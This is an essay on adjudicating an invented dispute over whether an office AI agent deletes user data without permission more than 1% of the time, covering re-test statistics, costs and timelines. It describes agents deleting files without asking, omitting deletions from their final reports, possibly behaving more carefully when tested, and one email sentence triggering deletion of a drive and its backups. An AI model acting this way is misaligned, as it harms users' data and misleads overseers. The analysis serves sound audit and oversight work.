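This dispute and its timetable are invented. Model K's developer has used the model to build an office agent that sorts files, answers emails and updates spreadsheets for customers. On day 0 the developer claims that version 1.4 of the agent, at its default settings, deletes user data without permission in at most 1% of customers' tasks. An auditor thinks the rate is higher. Their contract already names an adjudicator from a standing panel to decide the dispute alone, and a neutral operator to run any re-test.

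Real agents have had this problem. In July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported a handful of cases in which OpenAI's model wiped a user's home directory. Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who said this mostly happened when people gave the model full access without a sandbox.

Settings can change the rate a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in deliberately difficult office tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and 0.0% with one. A claim of "at most 1%" that didn't mention the policy would have been true of the tests with the policy and false of those without it.

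### From 60 assertions to six

| Day | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim | The developer files 60 factual assertions in support of the 1% limit |
| 7 | Challenge | The auditor reports 2 deletions in 60 tasks of its own |
| 14 | Admissions and notices | The auditor admits 42 assertions and asks for proof of 18 |
| 21 | Disclosure | The developer's records prove 12 of the 18 |
| 42 | Re-test | The operator finds 6 failures in 200 runs |
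| 46 | Joint expert statement | The experts agree on the count but not on the cause |
| 50 | Hearing | Each side has two hours |
| 55 | Decision | The adjudicator rejects the 1% claim |
| 60 | Publication | The decision appears with a short reply from each side |

The developer found 4 unauthorised deletions in 1,000 test tasks, which is respectable evidence because an agent with a true rate at the 1% limit would do that well only about 3% of the time. The auditor's 2 deletions in 60 tasks are much weaker evidence, because the same agent would produce at least that many about 12% of the time. But both deletions happened in cluttered folders that held several versions of the same document, and the developer had tested only new, tidy folders. This is a specific reason to doubt the developer's claim, so the dispute goes ahead.

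The 42 admitted assertions include the version number, the settings and the definition of a deletion. The 12 proved from records include the assertions that the log contains all 1,000 runs and that the confirmation policy was on in each. Facts like these are worth checking even when nobody suspects dishonesty. For example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests.

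That leaves six assertions that only a new test can settle:

1. The agent deletes user data without permission in at most 1% of tasks.
2. It asks before deleting more than ten files at once.
3. It reports every deletion in its final message.
4. It never deletes anything outside the folder the user named.
5. Users can restore whatever it deletes.
6. Clutter doesn't make deletions more likely.

The operator draws 200 tasks at random from work that customers have agreed to share, and rebuilds them in closed test accounts. Some contain instructions such as "clean the folder". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report on an earlier coding model, gives that instruction as an example of a simple request that can hide a dangerous operation. Both sides accept before the run that these tasks represent customers' work.

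### Six failures in 200 runs

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the probability of six or more failures is 1 minus the sum of

C(200, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

for *k* from 0 to 5, which is about 0.016. The contract sets a 5% threshold and puts the burden of persuasion on the auditor, because most deleted files are recoverable. The auditor therefore wins. With five failures the probability would have been 0.052, and the auditor would have lost. So much shouldn't depend on one run, which is why the decision also needs to give a range for the true rate.

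At the hearing, the developer's best argument is that the adjudicator should combine the two tests, which together contain 10 failures in 1,200 runs, or 0.83%, within the limit. According to the joint expert statement, however, if both sets of tasks carried the same risk, at least six of the ten failures would fall in the smaller set only about 0.2% of the time. The tests almost certainly measured different things, and the developer has already accepted that the operator's tasks represent customers' work.

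The adjudicator's decision might read:

1. *Scope.* This decision covers version 1.4 at its default settings.
2. *The rate.* The agent deleted data without permission in 6 of 200 tasks. The claim of at most 1% fails. The best estimate is 3%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%.
3. *The developer's test.* The records are genuine and complete, but tidy folders don't represent customers' work.
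4. *Asking and reporting.* Both assertions are false. In one run the agent deleted 14 files without asking, and in two runs its final message left out a deletion.
5. *Other folders.* The agent deleted nothing outside the named folder. In 200 runs, this shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.5%, which isn't "never".
6. *Restoring files.* The operator restored the files in all six failed runs. Six cases are too few to prove that users can always do so.
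7. *Clutter.* Five failures occurred in the 100 cluttered folders and one in the 100 tidy ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 11% of the time, so the cause remains open.
8. *Remedy.* The developer must withdraw the 1% claim by day 60. It may file a new claim with new evidence.

The decision doesn't settle whether customers should accept a 3% rate, how the agent behaves with full access to a computer, or whether it recognised the test and took more care than usual. It also makes no finding that the developer acted dishonestly, since a developer that tests tidy folders may not have thought about untidy ones.

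### What the dispute costs

Running the agent is the cheap part. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports costs of $0.08 to $32 per task on a common software test, depending on the model and the software around it. At those prices, 200 runs would cost between $16 and $6,400. Two other studies paid much less than the upper figure:

- *StealthBench* (2026) tested eight models on hacking tasks in 771 runs, used three AI judges to score them, and spent $345 in total.
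- *PiSAs* (2026), a test of how agents handle private information, averaged about $0.24 per run with judging. Its most expensive arrangement of agents cost nearly five times as much per run as its cheapest.

The newest models can cost more. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A long task using a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $10, so 200 of them would cost $2,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) warns that these costs add up when developers repeat a test dozens of times, but a re-test normally happens once.

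People cost far more. The estimates below assume $1,500 per person-day, $400 an hour for the adjudicator and one hour to build each test task:

| | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 38 days: 16 on the claim and records, 10 on disclosure, 12 on the re-test and hearing | $57,000 |
| Auditor | 47 days: 13 on the challenge and notices, 12 on reading disclosure, 22 on the re-test, hearing and publication | $70,500 |
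| Operator | 30 days: 25 building tasks, 5 running and checking them | $45,000 |
| Adjudicator | 60 hours | $24,000 |
| Computing | 200 runs at $10 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $198,500 |

AI models could do much of the task-building and reading, so these figures may be too high. Even so, the auditor's share is only just over half of the four person-months that the DeepMind review took.

The adjudicator's fee is in line with fees in British construction disputes. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) surveyed 166 people who work in the field. The most common hourly rate was £301 to £350, so 60 hours would cost roughly £20,000. The median total fee was lower, at £12,001 to £14,000.

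Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. A fully contested dispute would therefore add between a third and two-thirds to the price of a basic audit, which is too much to spend on every disagreement. One expert could decide a narrow question, such as whether a log is genuine, from documents alone. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, charges $1,500 for a single expert to decide an ordinary dispute over a web domain, or $4,000 for a decision within a month.

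Saving money on the re-test would be a mistake. If the agent's true failure rate were 2%, twice the limit, a test of 200 runs would produce the necessary six failures only about 21% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the auditor would need 16 failures and would get them about 85% of the time. The extra computing costs $8,000, but building 800 more tasks by hand would cost $150,000. A standing panel could spread that cost by keeping a large secret pool of tasks and retiring each one after use.

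### Whether 60 days is realistic

Existing fast procedures suggest that 60 days is possible but tight. A British construction adjudicator has 28 days by default and can usually decide without running an experiment. Only 16% of Nazzini and Godhe's respondents said cases typically took 28 days, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said longer. Most blamed complexity for delays, but 24% named the parties' behaviour as the main cause.

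Private arbitration is slower. In June 2026, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) introduced a fast track that parties can use if both choose it. The other side has 30 days to answer, and a single arbitrator should then decide within three months of a first planning meeting, according to the ICC's *Highly Expedited Arbitration Provisions*. The law firm Homburger estimates in *Revised ICC Arbitration Rules* that the process takes about four months. Another firm, HSF Kramer, calls the three-month limit ambitious in *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* because arbitrators routinely missed the ICC's earlier six-month limit.

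The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has published contract clauses that fit an AI dispute better. *Highly Expedited Arbitration* (2024) lists the aims as speed, technical understanding and confidentiality. Under one clause, arbitrators are appointed within 7 days and rule within 45 to 90 days (Daily Jus, 2024). Under another, an adjudicator normally gives an interim decision within 30 days, and the parties can go to full arbitration afterwards, according to the website International Arbitration.

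The developer chooses when to publish its claim, so it can have the records for all 60 assertions ready on day 0. Seven days after the auditor's notices should therefore be enough time to produce them, though the developer might fairly object that the EU gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The auditor can't prepare in the same way, so its first seven days are the hardest part of the timetable. A small auditor should be able to get another week if it asks by day 3.

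Model releases leave little room for delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps were 56, 28 and 49 days, all shorter than the timetable. The gap between GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November was longer, at 75 days. But if the 60-day procedure overran by half, as a 28-day adjudication does when it takes 42 days, it would take 90 days and exceed that gap too. People often keep using an old model after its successor appears, so a late decision can still be useful, though to fewer people.

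Four things could plausibly go wrong before day 60.

### The developer replaces the model on day 20

Suppose the developer releases version 1.5 the day before disclosure and argues that the dispute is now moot, meaning a decision would no longer make any practical difference. The new version may be an honest fix or a way to avoid an embarrassing result.

A release planned for the next 60 days is a warning sign, so the developer should have to disclose its schedule on day 0. The contract should then keep the case about version 1.4 open while any customer uses that version or the developer relies on its test results. American courts apply a similar rule to defendants that voluntarily stop the disputed conduct, because they could otherwise resume it once the case was over. If nobody uses version 1.4, the developer can end the case by withdrawing the claim and paying the auditor's costs so far.

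Neither side should assume that a finding about the old version applies to the new one. In the office tests without a confirmation policy, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% with GPT-6 Astra. A new model can also be worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates were low. The operator should therefore run the same 200 tasks on both versions before the developer sees the tasks.

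This would add about $9,500, including five more days of the operator's time, and it might not settle much. If version 1.5 failed once, in a task that version 1.4 had passed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The developer also has to maintain a version it wants to retire, which may have security holes that the new one closes.

### One side sends 5,000 requests

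On day 13, the developer sends the auditor 5,000 requests for admission, or about 83 for each of the 60 assertions. An AI model could write them in an afternoon for a few dollars. Answering them at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or 104 working days, more than twice the time the auditor budgeted for the entire dispute. The auditor could also use an AI model to answer them, but a careless answer might become a binding admission.

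A large batch of near-identical requests just before a deadline is the obvious warning sign. The contract should cap each side at 40 requests, as suggested earlier, and give the sender one day to choose which 40 to keep. The rest lapse, and the recipient admits nothing by leaving them unanswered. The timetable keeps running, so the extra requests don't delay the dispute.

A fee for extra requests would work less well. At $50 each, the other 4,960 would cost $248,000, which a frontier developer might pay to exhaust a critic. The ICC's fast track goes further, letting the arbitrator limit submissions and refuse all requests for documents. Refusing every request would be dangerous here because the developer holds nearly all the documents.

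The cap could also help a developer with something to hide, since an auditor might need a 41st question to uncover a missing log. The adjudicator should be able to allow more requests when an answer reveals something new, but hearing arguments about whether to allow them might take half a day that the timetable doesn't have.

### The auditor runs out of money

Suppose the auditor has spent its budget by day 30 and can't pay an expert to read the re-test transcripts. If the case ends there, the 1% claim stands because the auditor ran out of money.

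This problem also occurs outside AI. In Nazzini and Godhe's survey, 18% of respondents had taken part in an adjudication started by an insolvent party during the previous year. AI auditors are also small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. The estimated 47 days of work would occupy about one full-time employee for the whole 60 days, so five disputes at once could occupy a quarter to a third of Apollo's staff.

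On day 7, the adjudicator should compare each side's budget with the expected cost. If the adjudicator waits for a missed payment, there may be too little time left to narrow the dispute. Under its rules, the ICC asks the parties to pay equal shares in advance, and if one doesn't pay, it may invite the other to cover the difference. The ICC doesn't send the arbitrator the file until it receives the money it requested. In a dispute over an AI audit, that would let a developer stall the case by withholding its share if the auditor couldn't afford to pay both.

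A better rule would require $141,500 in a neutral account before day 0, enough to pay the operator, adjudicator and auditor and to cover computing. The auditor would receive its $70,500 in stages, whatever the result. If the auditor still collapsed, the re-test would continue and another auditor could use the remaining money. The deposit should come from a common fund if one exists, and otherwise from the developer.

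Under this rule, developers pay for challenges to claims that turn out to be true, and auditors have less reason to drop weak challenges. The adjudicator could limit this waste by deciding by day 10 whether a challenge has a specific basis and rejecting it if it doesn't. Smaller developers would still struggle to find $141,500, so they should be able to choose the cheaper documents-only procedure.

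### Danger appears before the hearing

On day 44, while checking the re-test transcripts, the operator finds that one sentence in an ordinary email can make the agent delete a company's shared drive and its backups. Customers are using the agent, and the hearing is six days away.

The danger is urgent because the harm is irreversible, anyone who can send an email could cause it, and the operator can reproduce it. The contract should require the operator to report it to the adjudicator and both sides the same day. The adjudicator would give the developer 24 hours to respond and could then order a temporary restriction. Here the order could remove the agent's permission to delete anything but let it keep working. The order would expire with the decision on day 55 unless the adjudicator renewed it, and nobody would publish the sentence until the developer had fixed the fault.

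In arbitration, an emergency arbitrator can already act before the main tribunal exists, and the parties can combine this with a fast track, as A&O Shearman's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* explains. According to Mondaq's *The Revised 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026), the new rules allow emergency orders without notice to the other side and extend them to companies that didn't sign the arbitration agreement, which could matter if a subsidiary operates the agent. Orders without notice would rarely be justified here, because the developer is the party best able to switch off the permission.

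An emergency order can be wrong. Suppose the restriction costs customers $100,000 a day in extra work, or $1.1 million over the 11 days to the decision. If the fault would otherwise cause $50 million of damage, the order is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2.2%. The operator's reproducible test easily meets that standard, but a single anonymous report might not. The order is also binding only under the contract, so if the developer ignored it, the auditor would need a court or regulator to enforce it, and customers would keep using the agent in the meantime.
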